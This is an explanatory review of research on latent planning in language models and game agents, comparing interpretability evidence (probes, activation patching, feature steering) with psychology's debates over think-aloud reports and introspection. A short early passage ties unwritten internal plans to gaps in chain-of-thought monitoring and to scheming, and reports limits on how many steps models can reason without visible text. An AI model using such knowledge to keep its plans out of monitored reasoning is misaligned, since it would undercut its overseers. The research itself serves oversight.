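# Do AI Models Plan Ahead Internally? Testing for Hidden Planning with Methods from Cognitive Psychology

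## What would count as planning ahead inside a model?

Latent planning is planning that a neural network does in its internal computations without writing it down. A language model that ends a line of verse with a rhyme may have chosen the rhyming word before starting the line, or it may have written the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end. Both processes can produce the same poem, so to tell which happened, researchers have to study the computation as well as the text. They have done this for language models and for networks that play games such as chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

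Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed, because an observer cannot see a chess player's deliberation either. They infer it from what people say while thinking, what they do, and measurements of their eyes, bodies and brains. Psychologists have argued at length over how far to trust each kind of evidence.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a text, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. In its basic training, it learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. This procedure does not require the model to choose a token ten places ahead. If a model does make such choices, it learned to make them because doing so helped during training.

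Each prediction takes one forward pass, a single trip through a stack of layers. (Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model often used in this research, has 26.) At every layer, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token in the text so far. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, write $h_{\ell,i}$ for the list at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. These lists form a grid of places where a plan could be, with the tokens along the bottom and the layers stacked above them. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLPs transform the information at a single position. Information never moves from a later position back to an earlier one, so a plan for the end of a line must be somewhere before the words it is supposed to guide.

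Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer or action. Developers use it to monitor what a model is doing, but a monitor that reads only this text would miss a plan the model never writes down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) connects this gap in monitoring with scheming, in which a model works toward a secret goal.

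*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how much a model can work out without writing down intermediate steps. The test used a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length run out from a central node. The model receives the list of connections, the centre and the far end of one branch, and has to name the first node on the way there. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model must trace a whole branch before it can give even the first step. A depth counted if the model did detectably better than guessing. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned only on correct final answers, managed depths of up to five steps in a single forward pass. GPT-5.4, with its hidden reasoning switched off and a few examples in its prompt, managed seven. Models taught to write out the route backward from the target handled twenty steps easily.

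These results favour monitoring, though Xu and colleagues point to earlier work that trained small networks to look at least fifteen steps ahead in one pass by mixing easy graphs with hard ones. The limit seems to be on what models discover for themselves, and a model whose training happened to contain a graded series of such problems might look further ahead.

### Reading activations and changing them

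Researchers have two ways of getting at activations. They can read them, or they can intervene on them.

Researchers usually read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to extract one chosen piece of information. For example, a researcher might record the activations at the line break after the first line of many rhyming couplets, and note the word the model later used to end each second line. If a probe trained on this data can predict that word for new couplets, then information about the word was present at the line break. This doesn't show that the model used the information. Ma and Rui explain that attention may routinely bring information about the first line's rhyme word to the line break, even if no later computation uses it.

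To intervene, a researcher changes activations while the model is running and watches the output. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. If one prompt ends its first line on "fright" and another on a word with a different sound, the researcher can copy the line-break activations from the second run into the first and see which sound the model rhymes with. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model toward a concept, or subtracts it to push the model away. Ma and Rui used both probes and patching, and the two methods gave different results in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. A probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but patching the activations there barely changed the rhyme.

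Many studies work with features instead of raw activations. An auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, breaks the activations down into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one thing, such as the word "rabbit". Researchers can then turn a single feature up, down or off.

### Reports, behaviour and internals

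In psychology, process tracing means collecting data while a person does a task, in order to infer the steps behind the result. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, define such data as "time-dependent, predecisional observations". They sort the methods into four groups: people's reports of their own thoughts; movements, such as where people look or which boxes of information they open; bodily signs, such as pupil size and heart rate; and methods that record from the brain or act on it, for example by magnetically stimulating a chosen region. They rate every method for distortion risk, the chance that the measurement disturbs the process under study.

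The evidence about neural networks falls into similar kinds. A chain of thought may serve as a report. Behaviour includes a model's answers and moves, and how these change when it gets more time. Activations correspond to brain recordings, and patching and steering correspond to brain stimulation. The data are far better than any a neuroscientist can get. Functional MRI resolves brain activity to roughly one to three seconds, while neurons fire within milliseconds. A researcher who has a network's weights can read every activation exactly and rerun the same input with a single number changed, but interpreting the results is still hard.

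Behaviour alone is not enough to show whether a model plans ahead, since a model could write a rhyming couplet with or without choosing the rhyme in advance. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data in the development and testing*, make a similar point about people, observing that the same choice can fit many different accounts of how a person reached it. Their example is the priority heuristic, a theory that people choose between gambles by checking their features in a fixed order. Because the theory spells out its steps, Johnson and colleagues could compare them with records of which information people looked at. The records were largely inconsistent with the steps, so a theory can predict people's choices and still be wrong about how they make them.

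Planning is especially hard to study. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) calls it inherently unobservable and reports that psychologists have mostly studied it by fitting computational models to people's choices. Asking people to describe their planning has had mixed results. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot had chess players narrate their thoughts while choosing a move, and the narrations of strong and weak players did not differ. The two groups did differ when they reconstructed positions from memory.

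### Forward planning and backward planning

Researchers must define what counts as a plan before they can look for one in a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen object that most earlier studies treated evidence that a model has a goal as evidence that it reasons toward that goal. They set two causal requirements for a model that has received a text of $n$ tokens and contains a representation of some later word or concept $t$.

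Forward planning occurs when that representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k$ greater than 1. At least one token must come between positions $n$ and $n+k$, so ordinary next-token prediction does not qualify.

Backward planning occurs when the same representation also causes the model to write words leading up to $t$ that make it fit. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" only when both conditions hold.

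Hanna and Ameisen's main example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. Suppose the activations at "is" already contain a representation of "accountant". If that representation makes the model write "accountant" two tokens later, the model is planning forward. If it also makes the model write "an" rather than "a", the model is planning backward as well. They found features that fit this description in Qwen3-14B.

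A model might treat "an accountant" as a single chunk, in which case there is nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen address this objection with another task, in which there are five dogs and four leave. The model should continue "Now there" with "is 1", so the verb has to agree with a number the model hasn't written yet. It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog left" as a unit.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas". If a researcher deletes this representation, the model may no longer write "Austin", which would satisfy the forward condition. But "is" would come after "Texas" whether the capital were Austin or Houston, and even if the model had no representation of the capital. Unless the Austin representation helps to produce "is", the model has only retrieved a fact early and kept it until needed.

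If a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, as it could for a model that always prints the same token. Neither task requires planning, so a probe may succeed simply because the output is regular.

As the Texas sentence shows, the backward condition can hold only when the words before the goal depend on it. If none of those words needs adjusting, a model that had chosen its goal in advance would look just like one that was merely carrying a fact along. A failure to find backward planning is therefore informative only on tasks where the goal can affect earlier words. Verse is such a task, but "licenses" is hard to measure there because a given half-line may suit a dozen different endings.

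### Planning and improvisation

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) ask what would distinguish a model that plans from one that improvises. They start with a couplet that a team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had studied earlier in 2025. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the Anthropic team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "habit" instead. An improvising model would have generated the line token by token and picked a rhyme only at the last position.

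Nainani and colleagues turn this into two criteria. Write $y_n$ for the token that the model is about to produce and $y_m$ for some later token in its output. Future-token encoding requires a feature that points at the later token. To check it, they take the direction that the feature adds to the activations, pass it through the model's final step, which converts activations into a score for each token, and see whether $y_m$ is among the top few. Precursor influence requires that suppressing the feature early has consequences all along the way. They subtract a multiple of the feature's direction at an earlier position, let the model write on from there, and look for three changes:

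- the next token, $y_n$, is different;
- at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ is different;
- $y_m$ no longer appears in the output.

A model is planning for $y_m$ if at least one feature meets both criteria. If a feature points at $y_m$ but has an effect only at the position just before $y_m$, the model is improvising. Features that point at no future token are labeled "neither". The "can't say" label covers two cases. In the first, $y_m$ already occurs in the prompt, so the feature may reflect attention to that earlier occurrence. In the second, suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense, so the loss of $y_m$ is weak evidence, because nonsense is unlikely to contain $y_m$ anyway. By these criteria, Gemma 2 2B improvised the carrot couplet but planned in some programming tasks.

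The Texas sentence fails this test too, since the "is" would stay where it was. But the two definitions disagree about "an accountant". There, the planned word comes directly after the token it influences, so there is no token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ that could change. Read literally, the second requirement on the list excludes Hanna and Ameisen's clearest case. Nainani and colleagues say their criteria work at any distance, so they presumably did not intend this, but their definition suits plans of three tokens or more.

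A more important difference is that Nainani and colleagues require the tokens leading up to the goal to change, whereas Hanna and Ameisen require them to suit the goal. Suppose that suppressing "rabbit" makes a model write a fluent sentence about something else, in which "rabbit" would make no sense. This meets every condition on the list, even though the original line may not have been built to lead up to "rabbit". A more convincing test is to replace the goal and check whether the model writes a line that leads naturally to the new one. However, requiring a feature to point to a particular token is rather strict, since a plan for a rhyming sound or a topic might not qualify. Nainani and colleagues do not present their definitions as complete, and they list their assumptions, including that a plan always affects the tokens in between.

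Where an intervention works matters as much as how large its effect is. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) splits the claim about Claude's couplet into three separately testable parts: that intervening works at only one position, that this position is the line break well before the rhyme, and that features for the planned word are active there. A study could confirm that only one position matters and still have found improvisation, if that position is the last one before the rhyme. Changing activations there directly affects the choice of the next word, even in a model that never looks ahead.

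### Planning as comparing futures

Psychologists define planning more strictly than this. Kuperwajs and colleagues define it as making a decision by mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and then selecting the one with the highest expected value. The standard picture is a decision tree, which branches at every choice. A person who has $K$ options at each of $N$ steps faces $K^N$ possible sequences, so five options over six steps already give 15,625. Much of the research on human planning concerns how people avoid considering every sequence. A model that settles on "rabbit" and writes toward it is pursuing a goal, but it doesn't necessarily meet this definition, because it may not have weighed "rabbit" against any alternative.

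Research on game-playing agents started with the strict sense of planning and then had to loosen it. Textbook definitions require an explicit model of the environment, which the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes an agent that played Sokoban very well without such a model. The agent also solved considerably more puzzles when it got extra thinking time before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. The paper leaves open whether a definition of planning should exclude such an agent.

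In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside an agent of the same type. They note that complicated rules of thumb could produce planning-like behaviour, so they set three requirements for what happens inside the network. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence what it does. The agent can predict consequences in any way, so an explicit model of the world is no longer required. Sokoban suits this test because the player can push boxes but never pull them, and one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable many moves later.

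Even planning in the strict sense can happen without a search that tries one path after another. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes planning as inference, in which a network settles into a whole sequence of actions that satisfies its goals and constraints. Such a network would evaluate many possible futures in parallel. It would be quick in familiar surroundings, whereas search is slow but adapts more easily to new ones. Someone who looked only for a step-by-step search inside a model could miss this kind of planning.

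### A ladder of claims

The definitions differ mainly in how much they demand, and one can arrange the demands from weak to strong.

1. A future output is decodable. A researcher can predict a later word, move or answer from the activations, and can do so better than from simple regularities such as word frequency.
2. The representation is causally used. Changing it changes the later output.
3. It shapes the intermediate steps. Changing it also changes the words or moves on the way there, and they change so as to suit the new goal.
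4. The network compares alternatives over several steps. Its activations represent more than one course of action and something about where each would lead, and what it does depends on the comparison.

The sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 shows only decodability. The Austin example plausibly shows causal use, and the "an accountant" example plausibly shows a plan shaping the step before it. Bush and colleagues try to show the comparison of alternatives. In these terms, Hanna and Ameisen object that earlier studies showed decodability and called it planning. Forward planning corresponds to causal use, and backward planning corresponds to the shaping of intermediate steps.

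Ma and Rui's terms cover the lower half of the ladder. They call a representation planning-compatible when a probe can read the future rhyme much better at one position than at others. They call a position a causally active planning site when replacing its activations with those from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output toward that rhyme. Finding such a site establishes causal use, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the line adapted to the new rhyme or only the last word changed.

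Evidence that a model compares alternatives is easy to overstate. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, but this doesn't show that it worked out what line each would need and preferred one for that reason. Finding the right branch in the star graphs of Xu and colleagues takes several steps of computation, but it doesn't require comparing branches. Attention patterns in the small network that they trained from scratch suggest that it often worked backward from the target to the centre, a method that reaches the answer without considering any other branch.

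The ladder doesn't measure how far ahead a plan reaches. This distance, called the planning horizon, is counted in tokens, moves or reasoning steps, and it can be short or long on any rung. When a model writes "an" because it plans to write "accountant", the plan shapes the text over a horizon of two tokens. A model might also hold a usable representation of the last word of a paragraph but write everything before it without regard to that word.

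A successful intervention shows that a representation matters in the case tested, but a failed one may mean only that the researcher changed the wrong thing. Jacopin could not reproduce the line-break effect in four small open models by steering features that write a rhyme word into the output. Jacopin points out that this test would have missed a plan stored in other features.

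## When do people's spoken reports of their thinking count as evidence?

To find out whether a chess player chose a move in advance, a psychologist can ask the player afterward, or can have the player talk while thinking and record the speech, which is called a think-aloud protocol. Either kind of report can go wrong in two ways. Talking may change the thinking, so that the player plans more or less than they would in silence, an effect psychologists call reactivity. The report may also leave out steps that occurred or include steps that didn't, and its veridicality is the degree to which it avoids both faults. A report can have one problem without the other. For example, a player might accurately describe a plan that they made only because they were asked to think aloud.

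The modern dispute began with choices rather than plans. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, choices and solutions. Other psychologists had already argued this from research on perception and memory. Most people can recall their mother's maiden name at once, for example, but have no idea how they did it. Extending the claim to why someone took a job or likes a friend is a much larger step, because people readily explain such things. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where those explanations come from.

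### Stockings, detergents and the outside observer

They found their best-known result by accident, while posing as consumer surveyors in shops and trying, without success, to manipulate the smell of some garments. In one study, 378 passersby compared four different nightgowns, and in another, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both groups favoured the item at the right-hand end of the table. With the stockings, people picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

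In a second experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then named things in various categories. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. All eight pairs that Nisbett and Wilson planted had this kind of effect, on average doubling the share of students who gave the target word from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet almost none mentioned a pair when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenter suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had. To check whether these students had insight into the influence, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported it by an estimate of the number who had been influenced. The ratio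 ranged from zero for some target words to 244 percent, so for some words far more students reported an influence than the estimated number who had been influenced.

People also reported influences that did not exist. When a power saw ran in the hall during a film, 55 percent of the viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but it had no detectable effect on any of the ratings.

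Nisbett and Wilson's most important experiment shows why these mistakes were not random. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. Five details varied from file to file: the applicant's looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each detail had affected each rating. The experimenters could calculate the real effects by comparing the ratings of women who had read different files. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered only general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

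In the correlations below, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and the observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers knew very well what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the observers, who had judged nobody, did just as well (.98). For the other three qualities, the readers knew almost nothing about what had influenced them, and the observers were wrong in the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared theories about what causes what. Most people know that a good academic record suggests intelligence, but few would guess that expecting to meet someone makes people rate her more kindly. People report a cause correctly when the shared theory happens to be right,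 though they feel as if they had looked inward.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that a person's report counts as evidence of awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has just a general description of the situation. Previously, psychologists had accepted any correct report. Nisbett and Wilson didn't think that people were hiding anything from themselves. The later review *Self-Knowledge* treats motives such as repression separately from mental processes that people cannot observe.

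### Objections to the sceptical view

Nisbett and Wilson raised several of the objections themselves. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong (though they were poor at predicting which influences were real). Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because it sounded silly. A planted influence may also have been one of several causes, and not the main one. For example, if a tenth of students would have given the target word anyway and a fifth gave it after learning the word pair, then about half of those who gave it needed no prompting, so a student who explained the answer by saying "My mother uses Tide" may have been right.

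The correlations in the Bellows experiment have a similar weakness. Each one compares averages for only five details, and group averages can't show whether individual readers knew what had influenced them. Some may have known that the spilled coffee had put them off and others that it had charmed them, but these opposite effects would cancel out in the averages.

Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that people know many private facts better than any observer does, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan. They called this access to content and denied only that it amounted to access to process. In one of their examples, a psychology professor solved a puzzle about two hanging cords and reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees. The image may well have occurred, and may even have helped, but it wasn't the process that solved the puzzle. By the same reasoning,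 a chess player who says "I'm going to bring the knight round to attack the queen" may be giving good evidence that the plan exists, but the player's explanation of where the plan came from would be much weaker evidence.

### What a person has available to say

Three years later, Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, agreed that people often make up explanations, but denied that this discredits spoken reports in general. In their view, critics had used "introspection" to cover very different kinds of report, from what someone says while solving a problem to the answer to a vague question an hour later. They treated speech as behaviour, like an eye movement or a key press, rather than a direct view of the mind, and argued that psychologists who use it need a theory of how people produce it. They later expanded the argument into a book, *Protocol Analysis*, revised in 1993.

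In their theory, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only about four familiar items at a time. The person can report these items directly. Some of them also reach long-term memory, which has an enormous capacity, but storing a new item there takes eight to ten seconds, and a later search may miss it or retrieve something similar instead. People cannot report information that never entered short-term memory.

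Someone multiplying 17 by 45 mentally will hold in mind, at different moments, the 7, the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the result 765, and could say any of these aloud. But a person adding 3 and 4 just retrieves 7. Similarly, recognising a face or a familiar pattern takes perhaps a tenth of a second, and only the outcome reaches short-term memory.

Practice makes thinking harder to report. A task that once took several attended steps becomes automatic, and its intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon liken this to compiling a computer program, which makes the program faster but hides its workings. An expert may therefore have less to report than a beginner. They mention de Groot's chess grandmasters, who tended not to voice the information that led them directly to a move. This may be why the narrations of strong and weak players looked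 so alike. If the strong players' advantage lay in what they recognised on the board, their speech would not have revealed it.

### Voicing a thought and explaining it

How much a report disturbs thinking should depend on how much work lies between the thought and the words. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation:

- Level 1: the thought is already in words, as in mental arithmetic, and the person just says it. This should neither slow the thinking down nor change it.
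- Level 2: the person has to turn an image or some other wordless thought into speech. This takes time, and parts may go unsaid, but the steps of the thinking should stay the same.
- Level 3: the person has to select, infer or explain. Drivers who must call out every hazard have to keep checking whether what they see counts as one. Solvers who must justify each step have to look for reasons that they might not otherwise have thought about. The request puts new material into short-term memory, and the thinking may take a different course.

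The difference between voicing and explaining therefore doesn't depend on speaking aloud. Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, support this. In 1962 Gagné and Smith made some solvers give a reason for every move. These solvers needed fewer moves and later did much better on a harder version with six disks. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment and added a group who stated their reasons silently. That group improved as much as the group who spoke, so the benefit came from finding reasons rather than from speaking.

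Plain thinking aloud had much smaller effects. Karpf compared 40 people who thought aloud with 20 who worked silently on problems where they had to find which feature distinguished two letters. The groups solved equally many problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50 percent longer. Simon and Allen Newell compared seven people who thought aloud while proving theorems in logic with 64 who worked silently. Both groups tried much the same steps, including the same dead ends, about equally often.

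In one of Ericsson's own experiments, speaking may have reduced how far ahead people planned. Participants solved the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a small frame. On the first several problems, the people who spoke made more moves than those who didn't, which suggests that the silent players were thinking further ahead. Ericsson and Simon could not tell whether speaking caused the difference, because the two groups also entered their moves differently. The speakers told an experimenter which tile to move, while the silent players typed their moves into a computer and may have felt that a typed move was harder to take back. The possible effect matters because a method for studying planning should not change how people plan.

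Timing also matters. In a concurrent report, people speak while attending to the thought. A retrospective report comes afterward, so people have to search long-term memory unless the task was short and they report immediately. Memories also blur together after dozens of similar trials. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" makes the problem worse, because people can answer it with a view about how one ought to do them.

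Ericsson and Simon show that the wording of a question affects how strong the answer is as evidence. If a researcher asks someone who has solved a problem, "Did you use X as a subgoal?", the solver may say yes without remembering anything. It is better to ask which subgoals, if any, the solver used. The evidence is best when the solver mentions X unprompted while describing what came next in the solution. All three answers report the same subgoal, but only the unprompted one is hard to give without remembering the solution.

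### How far this answers Nisbett and Wilson

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of the studies in the 1977 paper had asked people for information they never had. In one study, experimenters told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked them why. The comparison with other people had played no part in their thinking, so they could not remember it. Experimenters asked other participants how they would have reacted to a story if it had lacked certain passages, which nobody could answer from memory. If the shoppers paid no attention to where the stockings lay, they had no memory of the position to report either.

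The two sides also interpret an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931 differently. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Maier would casually brush against a cord to set it moving, and most people then found the answer within about 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them said that the moving cord had helped. Nisbett and Wilson doubted even these reports, because people who had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a string, credited that instead. Ericsson and Simon noted that the people who failed to mention the moving cord were those for whom the solution had come in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step did mention it. This fits their theory, in which a single act of recognition leaves no intermediate steps to report.

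The evidence is better for reports that people make during a task. In a card-sorting experiment, Dulany and O'Connell had people state the rule they were following each time they placed a card. Only 11 of the 34,408 placements did not follow the rule the person had just stated.

This answers Nisbett and Wilson only in part. Ericsson and Simon argued that too much time had often passed between the thinking and the question, but in Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments the question came within minutes or seconds. And if the shoppers couldn't report the effect of position because they had never attended to it, then Nisbett and Wilson were right about the shoppers. Ericsson and Simon defend a different kind of report, in which people say what is on their minds and leave the researcher to work out the causes.

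Ericsson and Simon's theory is also hard to disprove. Nobody can directly observe what a person attended to, so a defender can always blame a failed report on inattention. Ericsson and Simon admitted that the disputed studies contained little information about attention and that someone would need to run new ones.

The observer control can also be applied to thinking aloud. An outsider can guess that people judge stockings by their knit, but it is much harder to guess that a solver, forty seconds into a problem, was trying to get the 7 into the corner so that the 3 could follow. If a report this specific agrees with the solver's next moves, it contains something that shared theories could not supply. Silence is less informative, because a solver who never mentions a plan may still have had one. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote in 1945 that a protocol is "relatively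 reliable only for what it positively contains".

### Comparing speakers with silent solvers

By the end of the 1980s most researchers believed that thinking aloud slowed people down a little and did nothing else. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, thought that the belief rested on too few rigorous tests. They gave 24 students four tasks:

- unscrambling five-letter anagrams;
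- choosing the better of two gambles, such as a .32 chance of $6.90 or a .54 chance of $4.30;
- completing Raven's matrices, a test in which one finds the missing figure in a pattern;
- adding three three-digit numbers mentally.

Each student did every task, with a different reporting condition for each task. In one condition they worked silently, and in another they thought aloud and were told to say what they were thinking but not to explain it. In the remaining conditions they worked silently and reported their thinking immediately afterward while looking at their answer, the original problem or a replay of their own eye movements.

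Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that thinking aloud should not impair performance on anagrams and gambles, which people handle in words and numbers. It seemed more likely to impair performance on Raven's matrices, because solvers would have to translate pictures into words, and on addition, because speaking might push partial sums out of memory.

The results did not match these expectations well. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on the addition by 14. It did not significantly change accuracy on the anagrams, but students who thought aloud took 44 percent longer to do them. They also took 22 percent longer on the gambles. The matrices, which had seemed doubtful, were the only task on which thinking aloud did not significantly change either accuracy or speed.

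The loss on addition is not a serious problem for the theory, since Ericsson and Simon had warned in their book that speech could disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on memory. The gain on gambles is harder to explain. The students were supposed to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff, which requires tedious multiplication. Russo and colleagues speculate that people who work in silence take shortcuts, and that people take more care when they know someone will hear their errors. If they are right, a theory based on memory alone leaves out the effect of an audience. Only six students contributed to each combination of task and condition, though each of them solved 45 test problems.

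Accuracy also shifted in several of the conditions where students worked in silence and reported their thinking afterward. This may be because they knew they would have to explain themselves. The reports also seemed unreliable. When students had only their answer as a cue, they made far fewer statements per problem than students who had spoken while working, with 4.6 against 17.7 for the matrices and 7.6 against 10.1 for the addition. Russo and colleagues take this as a sign of forgetting. When students could see the addition problem again, they made 13.3 statements per problem, more than the students who had thought aloud. The extra statements are probably reconstructions, since anyone can look at a sum and work out which steps a person must have taken.

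Any conclusion about the accuracy of these reports is only probable, because nobody has a perfect record of the thinking to compare them with. Russo and colleagues used the think-aloud protocols as a benchmark but recognised that these might also have gaps. The benchmark was especially unreliable on the addition task, because speaking had damaged the students' performance. Russo and colleagues concluded that no theory could yet guarantee in advance that speech would be harmless for a given task, so researchers should check by comparing the speakers with a group that works silently. They still wanted to keep the method because, in their experience, nothing else gave as much insight into a person's thinking.

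### The average effect and the exceptions

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) conducted a meta-analysis of 94 studies that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked in silence. Simply thinking aloud had no statistically detectable effect on performance (r = −.03). But people who had to provide additional information, such as explanations of their thoughts, performed better than silent controls, according to the summary in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019). Thirty years earlier, Ericsson and Simon had predicted this difference between voicing thoughts and explaining them.

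But an average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. Russo and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy on one task and a large loss on another, but no significant difference between speech and silence across all four tasks combined. Double and Birney describe another exception, in which older adults who thought aloud while doing Raven's matrices gained an average of about 11 IQ points, even though nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults gained nothing, and the older ones showed no change on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The experimenters suspected that speaking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no support for this when they tested it.

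The longest-running disagreement concerns insight problems, puzzles whose solutions seem to arrive all at once. In 1993 Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported that people solved fewer of these when they put their thoughts into words, but did no worse on more analytic problems. Schooler had earlier found that people who described a face became worse at recognising it, an effect he named verbal overshadowing. On this view, some thinking cannot be put into words, and speaking interferes with it.

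Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that insight needs no hidden process of its own. They relied on a 1937 experiment in which Durkin had people think aloud while solving block puzzles. Some reported sudden insights, but Durkin could always trace the steps leading to the idea in what they had said. Ericsson (2002) later applied the same framework to verbal overshadowing, and distinguished procedures that let people express their thoughts freely from those that had produced the effect. This distinction is a good answer to the experiments with faces, in which people had to compose a description they would not otherwise have needed, but it works less well for experiments in which solvers only thought aloud. Durkin's evidence does not settle the matter either, because people who reached their insights gradually while speaking might not have done so in silence.

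Even an effect of exactly zero in the meta-analysis would be evidence only about reactivity, meaning whether thinking aloud changes performance. People who think aloud might solve as many problems as people who work silently, yet mention only half of their thoughts. Half-formed thoughts are the most likely to be left out, and a plan may well start as one.

### Thousands of transcripts at once

Researchers rarely tested such questions on a large scale because the method was so laborious. Someone had to transcribe every recording and then code it by sorting each remark into a category or a step of the solution. Classic studies often had only a handful of participants. Speech recognition and language models have now made both jobs much less laborious. Some of the earliest uses of these tools were in research on risky choice, where Xie, Xiong and Wilson, among others, began in 2023 to infer how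 people reach decisions from what they say while deciding. That work mostly classified whole utterances.

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the individual steps of people's thinking. They recruited 700 people online to play the Game of 24, in which players combine four given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. They asked 640 players to say everything that went through their minds and did not ask the other 60 to do so. A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the player's search. The points of the graph are the sets of numbers still available, and the links are the operations the player tried. When a player worked backward, for instance by asking whether the numbers could make 12, the model recorded a subgoal.

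Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand, which took more than eight hours on average. The best model coded all 4,947 usable trials in under two hours for $74. It agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other, though its graphs usually looked sensible.

On the same problems, players who thought aloud found a solution in 49 percent of trials and the control group in 53 percent, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group was clearly slower, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7. Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether thinking aloud changed which problems people found hard, which would suggest a different way of thinking. It apparently didn't, since problem difficulty for one half of the think-aloud group correlated at .83 with difficulty for the other half and at .79 with difficulty for the control group.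 The results of this large experiment are broadly consistent with the meta-analysis, but with only 60 people in the control group, it could not rule out a small loss of accuracy.

The transcripts also have many gaps. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 trials they collected because the player had said nothing relevant to the task, even though an automatic monitor told players to speak whenever they fell quiet.

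What the players said was related to how well they did. Those who voiced one subgoal solved 65 percent of their problems, compared with 53 percent for those who voiced none, although players voiced subgoals in only 9 percent of trials. Players solved 20 percent of the problems that required division, and 47 percent of those who failed on such problems had never mentioned dividing. Division may not have occurred to them, or they may have considered it without saying so.

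These results link speech to success, but they do not show that speech predicts what a person will do next. The link between subgoals and success was weaker, or not significant, when Wurgaft and colleagues used codings from two other language models, which made more errors. The coding model was also given the player's submitted answer, so the graphs are not independent of the outcome. To test whether a spoken plan guides behaviour, researchers would have to hide the answer from the coder and predict the player's final equation using only what the player said early in the trial. That prediction would have to be more accurate than a guess by someone who knew the four numbers but had never heard the player speak.

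## Can hidden stages of thinking be inferred from behaviour?

People who think aloud often fall silent while they are still working on a problem. Response times give psychologists a much older kind of evidence that doesn't depend on speech. If thinking proceeds in steps and each step takes time, response times should reveal something about the steps. But a response time is a single number, and many different sequences of steps could produce it.

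### Subtracting one task from another

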